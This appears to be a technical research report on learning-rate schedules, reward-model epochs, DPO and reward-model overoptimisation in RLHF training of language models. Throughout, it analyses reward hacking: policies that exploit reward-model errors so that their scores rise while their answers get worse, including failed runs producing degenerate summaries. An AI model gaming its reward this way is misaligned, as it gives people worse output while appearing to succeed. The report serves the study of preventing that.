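In PPO, a lower learning rate makes each update smaller, so reducing the rate during training limits how far the policy drifts over a run. On simulated robots, lowering the rate to zero usually helps a little. In a limited comparison on a language model, falling and constant rates gave similar results overall. Many recent teams keep the rate constant, partly because they rarely know in advance how long a run should last.

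### Fresh answers, fixed reward model

A reward model trains on a fixed set of labels and can memorise them. The policy writes new answers for every batch and the reward model scores them, so the policy has no fixed set of labels to memorise. Only the prompts repeat, and repeating them many times seems to do little harm. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, trained Qwen3 language models on about 13,000 maths problems in batches of 64, with rewards for correct final answers. In one run they kept only 2.5% of the problems, or roughly 325. After 300 steps the model had trained on each problem about 59 times and was still improving.

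The reward model and its mistakes, however, stay the same throughout policy training. Suppose it gives summaries that end in a question half a point too much. Scoring new summaries doesn't average this error out, because it always favours the same kind of summary. A small learning rate averages out random noise, but the policy still moves steadily towards whatever the reward model overrates.

The theory behind linear decay also fits PPO less well, because it assumes a fixed loss. In PPO, each policy update changes the answers the policy generates, and therefore the data for later updates.

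### Ratios, clipping and drift

PPO's probability ratio starts at 1 for every batch, and the clip removes a token's gradient once the ratio has gone past the limit in the direction that its advantage favours. Suppose that, at the peak learning rate, one update raises the logarithm of a good token's probability by 0.1. If nothing else affects the token, four passes with a clip of 0.2 give these ratios:

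| Learning rate | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 | After pass 4 | Passes with the gradient clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 2 |
| 50% of peak | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0 |
| 10% of peak | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 0 |

Halving the learning rate leaves this token's final probability unchanged, because the clip was already limiting it. At 10% of the peak rate, the token never reaches the clip limit, so only the learning rate limits how far its probability moves. The share of clipped updates should therefore fall towards zero over an annealed run.

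The ratio can also move past the clip limit. In the first row, the second update takes it from 1.11, inside the limit, to 1.22, outside it. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that the first update on each batch is never clipped, so the optimiser determines its size. In the paper's tests on a simulated humanoid, the largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit.

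In *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman explain that changing the learning rate can largely make up for a change in batch size in ordinary gradient descent with small batches, but not in PPO, because of how PPO controls the size of policy updates. A team that changes its batch size therefore can't expect to correct for it by rescaling the old learning-rate schedule.

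For small updates, the KL divergence between one policy and the next is proportional to the square of the step size, so halving the learning rate cuts the divergence to a quarter. Lowering the rate linearly to zero, rather than holding it at its peak, cuts the KL divergence from the starting model to a quarter if the updates all point the same way, and to a third if their directions are random.

Those fractions hold only while the policy is still close to its starting model and the KL penalty has little effect. With a KL penalty, there is a best policy for the combined reward, one that makes each answer's probability proportional to

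π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

The learning rate doesn't appear in this formula. In a short run, annealing affects how close the policy gets to this optimum. In a run long enough to reach the optimum, annealing mostly reduces the policy's random movement around it.

### The value model slows down too

The value model has to keep learning throughout PPO training because its target changes whenever the policy does. Huang and colleagues start it as a copy of the reward model, so its predictions are reasonable from the beginning. They list a single learning rate for PPO training, and annealing that rate slows learning in both the policy and the value model.

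In a simple model, the value model's forecasts stay equally far behind their target as the learning rate falls. The model assumes that the target moves at a speed proportional to the learning rate and that the value model closes the gap at a rate also proportional to it, so the two effects cancel. Annealing reduces the noise in the forecasts but closes the gap only if the policy slows for another reason, such as having little left to gain. A team that wants the value model to catch up could give it a separate learning rate, as Engstrom and colleagues did in their robotics experiments.

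### The planned run length becomes a setting

The 2024 reproduction, whose policy made about 7,800 updates, shows how much the schedule changes the total step size. At a constant 3 × 10⁻⁶, the learning rates would add up to 0.0234. Linear decay to zero halves this to 0.0117, which is still more than five times the total for the reward model in the same project. (The settings list only says "Linear", so the end value of zero is an assumption.)

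Under linear decay, the first half of the run gets three quarters of the total step size. The rate at any moment also depends on when the team plans to stop. The table compares policies after the same one million answers, with the same peak rate but different plans:

| Planned length | Rate after 1 million answers | Summed step size so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million answers | 0% of peak | 0.0117 |
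| 2 million answers | 50% of peak | 0.0176 |
| 4 million answers | 75% of peak | 0.0205 |
| Constant rate | 100% of peak | 0.0234 |

If a team plans for two million answers and stops halfway because the summaries look good, its policy could have moved 50% further in total than the policy from a run planned for one million. It has also missed the small final steps that average out noise. The two policies are therefore different, even though both runs would log the same number of answers, prompts and updates.

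Lowering the learning rate to zero can distort comparisons between methods trained for different numbers of steps. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) compares a new training method with two others on maths problems, all with a short warmup followed by cosine decay. The two comparison methods ran for 150 steps, and the new one ran for 180 to check its stability over a longer run. If each schedule covered the whole run and ended at zero, the new method's learning rates added up to 20% more over the run, and at step 150 its rate was still about 8% of the peak while the others had reached zero. Comparing checkpoints at the same step would therefore not remove the difference in learning rates.

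Run length matters more when the reward is an imperfect proxy for human judgement. A longer schedule keeps the learning rate higher for longer, so a team that extends its run to train the policy better also weakens one of the limits on drift and gives the policy more room to exploit the reward model.

### Evidence from games and simulated robots

Annealing the policy's learning rate probably came from PPO code for games and robotics. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) documents OpenAI's public PPO code. By default, the learning rate falls linearly to zero, starting at 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for Atari games and 3 × 10⁻⁴ for robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The post reproduces the original results but doesn't test which details matter, and it cites two other studies for annealing.

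In one of these, Engstrom and colleagues tested four details of the code: annealing, reward scaling, the networks' starting weights, and clipping of the value model's updates. They trained agents with all 16 combinations on two simulated walking tasks, using five random seeds and the best learning rate for each combination. They report that annealing, reward scaling and the starting weights each had a significant effect, and that all three were necessary for the highest rewards. They show this in histograms and do not give a separate number for the effect of annealing.

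They do give figures for PPO with all its extra details, for a minimal version with a fixed learning rate, and for a version without clipping that could use the best combination of the other details:

| Task | Full PPO: reward | Minimal PPO: reward | No clipping: reward | Full PPO: policy rate | Minimal PPO: policy rate | No clipping: policy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,292 | 2,735 | 2,867 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.25 × 10⁻⁵ |
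| Hopper | 2,513 | 2,142 | 2,371 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Humanoid | 806 | 674 | 831 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

Annealing is only one of the nine extra details that together raised rewards by 17% to 20%. The tuned learning rates are more informative, because full PPO worked best with a rate 1.7 to 4 times as high as minimal PPO's. This is expected if annealing allows a higher peak rate, though the other details may also contribute.

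Without clipping, the best learning rate was 5 to 7.5 times lower than for full PPO, and the rewards were still higher than those of minimal PPO. A low enough learning rate can apparently replace much of the effect of clipping, at least on these tasks. The sharp drop in average score that Schulman and colleagues found in 2017 when they removed the clip may therefore have depended on the learning rate.

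Engstrom and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between successive policies on the humanoid task. With minimal PPO, it tended to rise throughout training. With full PPO, it peaked about halfway and then fell. A plausible explanation is that the policy became more sensitive to each update while the learning rate declined, but this is untested because they did not repeat the measurement with annealing as the only difference.

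In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) found a smaller benefit. They trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robotics tasks to study over 50 design choices. Linear decay to zero improved results on four of the five tasks, but the gains were very small except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where scores rose by 15%. They conclude that decay "is of secondary importance", whereas the learning rate itself had a very strong influence.

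Their scoring may understate annealing's effect on the final policy. They tested each agent every 100,000 steps and averaged the results over the whole run, so an agent that learned quickly scored well even if it finished no better. The steadier last part of an annealed run counts for little in that average. Engstrom and colleagues looked at final rewards, which may partly explain why they considered annealing more important.

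The agents in these experiments started from random weights, and the simulator supplied the reward that the researchers wanted to maximise. In preference-based training, the policy starts from a capable language model, and a higher reward may mean a worse answer.

### The reproduction's failed runs

Huang and colleagues trained all their policies with the linear schedule described above, and both the 2.8B and 6.9B models outperformed the 1.3B policy OpenAI released from its 2020 project.

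Lowering the learning rate does not by itself prevent overoptimisation. The two 1B policies described earlier were trained with the same schedule, but they still reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 and lost more than 80% of comparisons with the human-written summaries.

The combined reward, which includes the KL penalty, rose in both runs, so the optimiser was working as intended. Three quarters of the total step size was available in the first half of the run, so the policy could degrade well before the rate became small. After that, a small rate may even preserve the damage. If the reward model scores the degenerate text higher, the late updates move the policy closer to that text instead of away from it.

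These runs cannot show whether annealing reduced the damage, because Huang and colleagues did not train a version with a constant learning rate. The failures may also depend on the reward models. Each seed used its own reward model, so policies that failed and policies that didn't differed in their reward models as well as in the random choices made during PPO.

Huang and colleagues tested reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. The judge preferred summaries from the whitened version less often, but those summaries were also shorter, and among summaries of similar length the two versions performed about equally. A comparison of learning-rate schedules would also need to control for length, because a higher total step size could win more comparisons just by leading the policy to write longer summaries.

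### Recent recipes often keep the rate constant

InstructGPT already kept its policy's learning rate constant after warmup in 2022. Many newer systems replace PPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and each answer's advantage is its reward relative to the others, so no value model is needed. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes an influential GRPO variant for training models to reason about maths. The variant's learning rate rises over 20 rounds of sampling and then stays at 10⁻⁶.

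The DAPO paper gives no reason for the constant learning rate, but it explains two related choices. It drops the KL penalty because a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. It also replaces the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer, to avoid reward hacking. Both reasons make drift less of a concern, so there is less need to lower the learning rate. Neither reason applies when a learned reward model scores the answers.

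*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses what it calls fairly standard DAPO settings. Its learning rate stays at 10⁻⁶ after five warmup updates, in a run of only 35 steps. Training makes one pass over each batch, apparently in a single update. The probability ratio is then close to 1 at each gradient computation, so clipping has little effect. There is also no KL penalty, so the learning rate is the main limit on how far the policy moves in such a recipe.

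Decay has not disappeared. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) treats warmup with cosine decay as an addition to test, on top of a main set of 18 runs. These are the settings side by side:

| System | Algorithm | Peak policy rate | Schedule | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | PPO | Not listed with the other settings | Constant after warmup | Yes |
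| Huang and colleagues, 2024 | PPO | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Linear decay | Yes |
| *DAPO*, 2025 | GRPO variant | 10⁻⁶ | Constant after warmup | No |
| *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, 2026 | GRPO variant | 10⁻⁶ | Constant after warmup | No |
| *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, 2026 | GRPO variants | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Cosine decay after warmup | Yes |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues for a constant learning rate. Its strongest reason is that teams stop reinforcement learning when the results look good, so they can't set the end of a decay schedule in advance. If a team must use decay, the guide recommends a linear schedule over a generous training budget and stopping early, which usually leaves the final rate well above zero.

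Two of its other reasons are weaker. It claims that at a rate of about 10⁻⁶, further decay makes the updates too small to notice, but Zhang and colleagues trained at a constant 10⁻⁷ and their model still changed substantially. It also claims that PPO's adaptive KL controller already adjusts the effective step size. But the controller adjusts the weight of the KL penalty, which changes the training objective, and recipes such as DAPO's have no KL penalty.

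### Tests on language models

*Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares constant and decaying learning rates in a limited search on a medical task in which models assign hospital stays to diagnosis-related groups. The two schedules gave comparable results overall. The constant rate did better at a peak of 10⁻⁶, but its advantage shrank at 3 × 10⁻⁶, the better of the two peaks. This is probably because 10⁻⁶ was already too low, so decay slowed training further.

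Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* why such comparisons need a well-tuned learning rate. They raised the accuracy of two small language models on maths problems by 1.7 and 0.8 percentage points by using a predictor to choose training problems that the models were likely to solve about half the time. Standard GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of those gains. A difference of about a point between two schedules could also come from a badly chosen peak rate.

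Other experiments show why a team might want a rate that starts high and ends low. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model trained with GRPO for 80 steps on school maths problems gave these results:

| Constant or peak rate | Accuracy during the run | Accuracy at step 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.478 at step 30 | 0.372 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Not stated | 0.526 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Still rising at step 80 | 0.454 |

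The model trained at the highest rate learned quickly and then lost much of what it had gained. The model trained at the lowest rate was still improving, and its entropy was 0.516, compared with 0.143 at the middle rate. Entropy measures how varied a model's word choices are. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports a similar pattern for PPO, where a higher rate made accuracy rise faster but fluctuate more, and made entropy fall sooner. Lowering the rate during training might combine the fast start with a stable finish, but neither paper's learning-rate comparison tests that.

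All of these language-model tests used tasks with checkable answers. They provide little evidence about whether annealing would slow the exploitation of a learned reward model, where a policy's reward can keep rising while its answers get worse.

### Lowering the rate when trouble appears

Zhang and colleagues argue that a learning-rate schedule should respond to the training run instead of following a fixed plan. In their system, as in many others, one program writes the answers and another computes the gradients. Because of small rounding differences, the two programs give the same token slightly different probabilities. With a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁶, this mismatch grew until the 4B model's accuracy collapsed at around step 300. A constant rate of 10⁻⁷ suppressed the mismatch but slowed early progress.

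They also found that the number of passes over the problems did not predict the collapse, so a team could not use it to set the schedule in advance. With a quarter of the problems, the model passed over each one four times as often, but the collapse came slightly later than with the full set.

A sudden increase in answer length was a more useful warning sign. At around step 100, average answers grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. Zhang and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that the error in the gradient is at most proportional to the square of the length, so tripling the length raises that limit ninefold. Their schedule starts the learning rate at 10⁻⁶ and halves it at regular intervals until it reaches 10% of the starting value. The interval is about 1.8 times the step at which the length surges, which put the first reduction at step 204 for the 4B model and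 step 160 for the 8B model. Both models trained stably and reached higher peak validation accuracy.

This signal would not work everywhere. The 2024 reproduction limited summaries to 53 tokens, so its failing policies could not have produced a comparable surge. A team training against a reward model would need another warning sign, such as a rapid rise in KL divergence.

Fixing the mismatch between the training and inference programs may also reduce the need for decay. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a system in which the two programs agree exactly. Comparisons with this system showed that the mismatch alone can destabilise training, and that careful combinations of existing corrections perform almost as well as removing the mismatch.

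## Does an overfitted reward model produce a worse policy?

Teams stop after one epoch because further training can raise a reward model's held-out loss, and they assume that a lower held-out loss leads to a better policy. The evidence for that assumption is mixed. Very bad reward models ruin policies, and more labels usually improve policies. But in the closest thing to a direct test, two extra epochs lowered a reward model's benchmark score by almost six points, and the policy trained with it was still about as good as the one trained with the one-epoch model.

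### How overfitting could reach the policy

An overfitted reward model could most obviously produce a worse policy by giving wrong scores to unusual answers. Held-out loss is an average over typical pairs, so errors on a rare kind of answer hardly affect it. They matter much more in policy training, which favors whatever scores highest. If a reward model mistakenly scored one answer in a thousand above every correctly scored answer, only about 0.2% of held-out pairs would contain such an answer. But the highest-scoring answer in a sample of a thousand would be one of these mis-scored answers 63% of the time.

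Researchers call this selection method best-of-n sampling and often use it as a low-compute substitute for policy training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A reward model with 12 million parameters scored a language model's answers, and a much larger reward model stood in for human judgement. The small model's top-scoring answer out of 10 was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with that model and 0.48 with the large one. Its top-scoring answer out of 100 was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 with the small model and −0.34 with the large one. The small model may have chosen badly because it was weak, but a memorised bad label could cause the same kind of mistake.

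Overfitting can also add noise to the scores in general. If the noise is independent of true quality and both follow normal distributions, the real share of any gain in score is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the noise in the reward model's scores has a quarter of the variance of true quality, 80% of a gain in score is real improvement in quality. If the variances are equal, half of it is. This kind of noise slows improvement but never reverses it, so Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline in quality mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

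Overfitting could also harm the policy through PPO's value model, which some teams start as a copy of the reward model. Uniformly inflated scores do no harm here, because the value model's predictions and the scores it has to predict grow together. Memorisation could, though. The value model has to predict the final score from an unfinished answer, and if the copied network relies on memorised details of the labelled answers, its early predictions for new answers will be poor. This makes the advantages noisier and slows learning, but the value model trains on fresh answers and can recover. GRPO has no value model, so it avoids the problem. None of the experiments below isolates this effect.

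### Doubling the margins is like halving the KL penalty

Repeated training on single labels also inflates the margins. As the previous section explained, the best policy under a KL penalty makes each answer's probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). The score r and the penalty coefficient β appear only as a ratio, so doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

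The table shows this for a prompt with two possible answers that the starting model finds equally likely:

| Margin | β | Margin / β | Probability of the higher-scoring answer | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | 88.1% | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 2 | 88.1% | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.11 |

Doubling the margin triples the best policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, even though the reward model still ranks the answers the same way. Doubling β too, as in the last row, restores the original policy.

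Real margins are often much larger than these. Summaries A and B in the running example had a margin of 1.76, so at β = 0.05 the best policy would multiply the odds of B over A by e^35, or more than 10¹⁵. Training may well stop long before the policy gets that far. In that case, inflated margins matter more because they make the reward outweigh the penalty during training than because they change the final optimum.

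Normalising the scores can remove the effect. Dividing each reward model's scores by their standard deviation on a fixed set of the starting model's answers cancels any uniform factor. This works only if the division happens before the KL penalty is subtracted, because rescaling the total afterwards shrinks the reward and the penalty equally and leaves their ratio unchanged. Shifting the scores so that they average zero does not remove the effect. An adaptive controller that holds the KL divergence at a target would compensate by raising β.

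In some settings, the scale of the reward hardly matters. Best-of-n depends only on the ranking, so rescaling never changes its choice. Gao and colleagues also expected rescaling to make little difference to their PPO runs, because Adam cancels the scale of the loss. That reasoning works because they set the KL penalty to zero in almost all of those runs. With a penalty, rescaling the reward also changes its weight relative to the penalty, and Adam doesn't cancel that change.

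Normalisation divides rewards by a single number, so it removes only uniform inflation. A reward model that has memorised its training pairs may exaggerate margins between answers like the ones in those pairs but not between others, and normalisation doesn't correct that distortion.

### What the overoptimisation experiments varied

Gao and colleagues ran the 2022 experiments that are usually cited on how reward-model quality affects optimisation. They needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used InstructGPT's 6B reward model to choose between answers. They trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these choices, optimised a 1.2B policy against those reward models, and tracked the "gold" score, which is the score from the 6B model.

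The gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted these curves:

Best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

PPO: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

Here a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly further optimisation reduces it. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). Halving b while keeping a fixed would double the highest gold score and move the peak to four times the KL divergence. In the PPO runs, a was about the same for reward models of all sizes, but b was smaller for larger models. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even large reward models barely did better than guessing.

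Gao and colleagues also hypothesised that two reward models with the same validation loss would hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever combination of model size and data produced that loss. They found "some weak evidence" for this. The one-epoch rule relies on a similar hypothesis, but their models differed in loss because of their size or data, not because some had trained for too long. A model trained past its lowest loss may behave differently from one whose loss never got that low.

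They did test extra epochs once, in a footnote, to see whether the smallest datasets failed only because they gave the model too few training steps:

| Training | Validation loss (0.693 for guessing) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, 1 epoch | 0.686 | Near the level of guessing |
| 2,000 comparisons, 4 epochs | 0.684 | No change |
| 8,000 comparisons, 1 epoch | 0.655 | Substantially better |

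Validation loss predicted the gold score correctly here, but the test is weak evidence about overfitting because the loss didn't rise over the four epochs. Gao and colleagues don't say whether this comparison used PPO or best-of-n. It was probably best-of-n, which they used to test every combination of model size and dataset size.

A recent follow-up gives a formula for the value of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model each answer's true quality as a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. They prove that M comparisons and a KL budget of K can raise the average quality by at most

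s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, going from 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons raises the data limit by only about 3%. The limit applies however a team uses the comparisons, so it holds for any number of epochs. A second pass leaves M unchanged and can only bring the reward model closer to the limit or take it further away.

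Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained for one pass on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A 70B reward model supplied the labels. For the 0.6B model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, but one based on log M explained 99.0%. The pattern held when noise changed 33.6% of the labels. They used best-of-n and a calculated version of the best KL-penalised policy instead of training policies.

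### New labels after five epochs

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained policies using reward models that had each been trained for five epochs. The models were small, with 410 million parameters in the policy and 70 or 160 million in the reward models. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, a 7B reward model labelled the answer pairs, and they trained a new reward model and then a new policy.

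In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. The KL penalty could do little to prevent this, because its coefficient was 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 lowered the reward by only 0.02. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence. Training on the labels from all rounds worked better than training on only the newest labels or on a sample of constant size.

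These results suggest that new labels on the policy's own answers can correct much of the damage in a reward model trained on each label five times. Pooling the labels also increased the number of training steps, but the 2022 footnote suggests that the new labels matter more than the extra steps. Wolf and colleagues report no runs with fewer than five epochs, so their results don't show whether five epochs caused the early collapse.

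Wolf and colleagues also found that policies improved steadily when they restarted from the supervised model in every round, but often failed to recover when they continued from an overoptimised policy, even with a better reward model. A team that has overfitted its reward model may therefore need to discard the policy too.

### Better scores on held-out pairs, worse policies

A reward model with higher held-out accuracy can produce a worse policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that a reward model must also separate the answers that the policy is likely to write. They measure this by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores across the policy's own answers to a prompt. If the scores are nearly equal, the policy gets almost no signal about which answers to make more likely, even when the ranking is perfect. They prove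 that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time.

They tested the idea with a 2.8B policy and several reward models, including these three:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on pairs of the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
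| Trained only on pairs from the dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, with the scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model with the perfect ranking improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models. Across all the reward models in the experiment, the true improvement after one pass over the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. The second correlation is negative partly because Razin and colleagues deliberately built the perfectly accurate model to have low variance. The average of accuracy and variance predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

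The first two rows matter more for choosing the number of epochs. A team that relied on held-out pairs from the dataset would prefer the second model by 13 points, although it was less accurate on the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues found that such models trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy exploits mistakes in the scores. If an extra epoch changes accuracy differently on the dataset's answers and the policy's, testing on ordinary held-out pairs won't detect the difference.

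The wider spread of scores from overfitting does not necessarily help the policy. Razin and colleagues put all the reward models on the same scale before comparing them, so uniform inflation would not count as higher variance. No one measured how the normalised variance changes from one epoch to the next in these experiments. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs, which give the policy more time to overoptimise.

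Standard benchmarks have also been poor predictors of policy results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after policy training. *RewardBench 2* is a better predictor of best-of-n results. Across 113 reward models, its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answer each model chose from 16 candidates.

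The link was much weaker for PPO. The benchmark's developers used 17 reward models to train policies, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open supervised fine-tuned model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Suitable reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 all produced policies that averaged about 60. A reward model deliberately trained on reversed labels lowered the policy's average to 38.0. The reward model's origin also mattered. One built from a different Llama model had the highest benchmark score of the 17, at 72.9, but its policy averaged only 54.5.

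### Changing only the number of epochs

The same PPO experiments include four pairs of reward models whose listed settings differ only in the number of epochs. These pairs are the closest thing to a direct test of the one-epoch rule, although the developers did not design them for that purpose.

| Starting model and data | Learning rate | Epochs | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
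|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu SFT, Tulu pairs | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 → 3 | 55.6 → 49.8 | 60.7 → 60.2 | 51.5 → 48.0 |
| Tulu SFT, Tulu pairs | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 → 3 | 60.0 → 59.9 | 60.1 → 59.6 | 52.2 → 51.2 |
| Tulu RL, Tulu and Skywork pairs | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 → 2 | 64.8 → 68.7 | 59.9 → 59.8 | 51.7 → 52.4 |
| Tulu SFT, Skywork pairs | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 → 2 | 65.6 → 66.7 | 58.5 → 57.0 | 49.2 → 50.0 |

The first row is the clearest case of a reward model that got worse with repetition. At this high learning rate, its benchmark score fell by 5.8 points, and the answers it picked from sets of 16 were 3.5 points worse. The PPO policy's score fell by only half a point. This loss could easily be chance, since two other reward models with identical listed settings produced policies whose scores differed by 0.8 points.

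In the last row, by contrast, a second epoch improved the benchmark score and the best-of-16 result, but the policy was 1.5 points worse. This reward model had not been trained on the kind of prompts that the policy used, a mismatch that lowered PPO results in general. With only one pair of runs, chance may also explain much of the difference.

This evidence probably understates the harm that overfitting can do. Overoptimisation appears late in a run, but the developers report each policy's best intermediate checkpoint over several settings, which hides any later decline. They also used β = 0.05 and a learning rate of only 3 × 10⁻⁷ that decayed linearly, so their policies may not have moved far enough to reach the rare outputs that a reward model scores wrongly. The first row shows a clear loss even with best-of-16, which is also a weak search. A team that optimises harder could see that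 loss in its policy as well.

### DPO, where the reward model is the policy

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It takes the formula for the best KL-penalised policy and solves it for the score:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

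The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it drops out of the margin. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y_c|x) / π₀(y_c|x) ) − β · log( π(y_r|x) / π₀(y_r|x) ) )

Here y_c is the chosen answer and y_r is the rejected one. The policy's own probabilities now act as the scores, so a second epoch over the labels changes the policy directly.

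In DPO, β determines how far the probabilities must move to produce a given margin. The table shows the margin that fits each level of agreement and how much the policy must multiply the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one to reach it:

| Share of people who prefer the chosen answer | Best margin | Change in odds at β = 0.1 | Change in odds at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 1 | 22,000 times | 2.7 times |
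| 95% | 2.9 | 6 × 10¹² times | 19 times |
| 99% | 4.6 | 9 × 10¹⁹ times | 99 times |
| 100% | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

A larger β keeps the policy much closer to its starting model in the first three rows but makes no difference in the last. Azar and colleagues argued in 2023 that if a preference is certain, the policy that minimises the loss gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. Most pairs have only one label, so they enter the loss as certain preferences, as in the last row, even if a quarter of people would have chosen the other answer.

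Azar and colleagues suggested that RLHF with a separate reward model suffers less from this because, in practice, the reward model underfits its labels and its margins stay finite. On that view, stopping after one epoch helps keep the policy close to the reference model, an effect usually credited to the KL penalty. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model that could underfit, so the learning rate and the number of epochs largely determine how far its policy moves.

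DPO policies can also overoptimise. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues that found the same rise and fall in quality without a reward model. But fitting the training labels almost perfectly doesn't always make the answers worse. Zephyr, a 7B chat model from 2023, was trained with DPO for three epochs. Its accuracy on the training pairs approached 100%, and its chat benchmark results did not suffer.

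Training accuracy of nearly 100% means that almost every margin had the right sign, but it doesn't show how large the margins were or how the policy's answers to new prompts had changed. Zephyr's developers could check those answers directly after each epoch. With a separate reward model, a team must do a full policy training run for each number of reward-model epochs it wants to compare.

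## How can one choose the number of epochs and the schedule, and train longer safely?

Policy training takes a lot of compute, so most teams choose the number of epochs by testing the reward model alone. *RewardBench 2* reports using 64 GPU-hours per epoch for each 8B reward model and 768 for each PPO run. Reward-model tests are easy to get wrong, though, because adding an epoch usually changes the learning-rate schedule too.

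### One long run cannot replace several short ones

The obvious test is to train for three epochs, save a checkpoint after each, and keep whichever does best on held-out pairs. If the learning rate decays over the whole run, the first checkpoint is not the model that a one-epoch run would have produced. The table shows the difference under linear decay to zero, with the same peak rate throughout:

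| Checkpoint | Learning rate at that point | Summed step size (annealed one-epoch run = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One-epoch run, end | 0% of peak | 1.00 |
| Three-epoch run, after epoch 1 | 67% | 1.67 |
| Three-epoch run, after epoch 2 | 33% | 2.67 |
| Three-epoch run, end | 0% | 3.00 |
| One-epoch run at a constant rate, end | 100% | 2.00 |

The epoch-1 checkpoint of a three-epoch run still contains noise that a one-epoch run would have averaged out as its learning rate fell to zero, so it probably looks worse than a real one-epoch model. Part of the improvement over the next two epochs then comes from the falling rate. The bias can also go the other way. If a high rate makes a model memorise more strongly, as Howard and Whitaker's experiments suggest, the longer run enters its second epoch with more memorised labels. Nobody can correct for these biases afterwards, so each number of epochs needs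 its own run with its own complete schedule.

The last row shows a similar problem with comparing schedules at the same peak, because the constant run has twice the summed step size.

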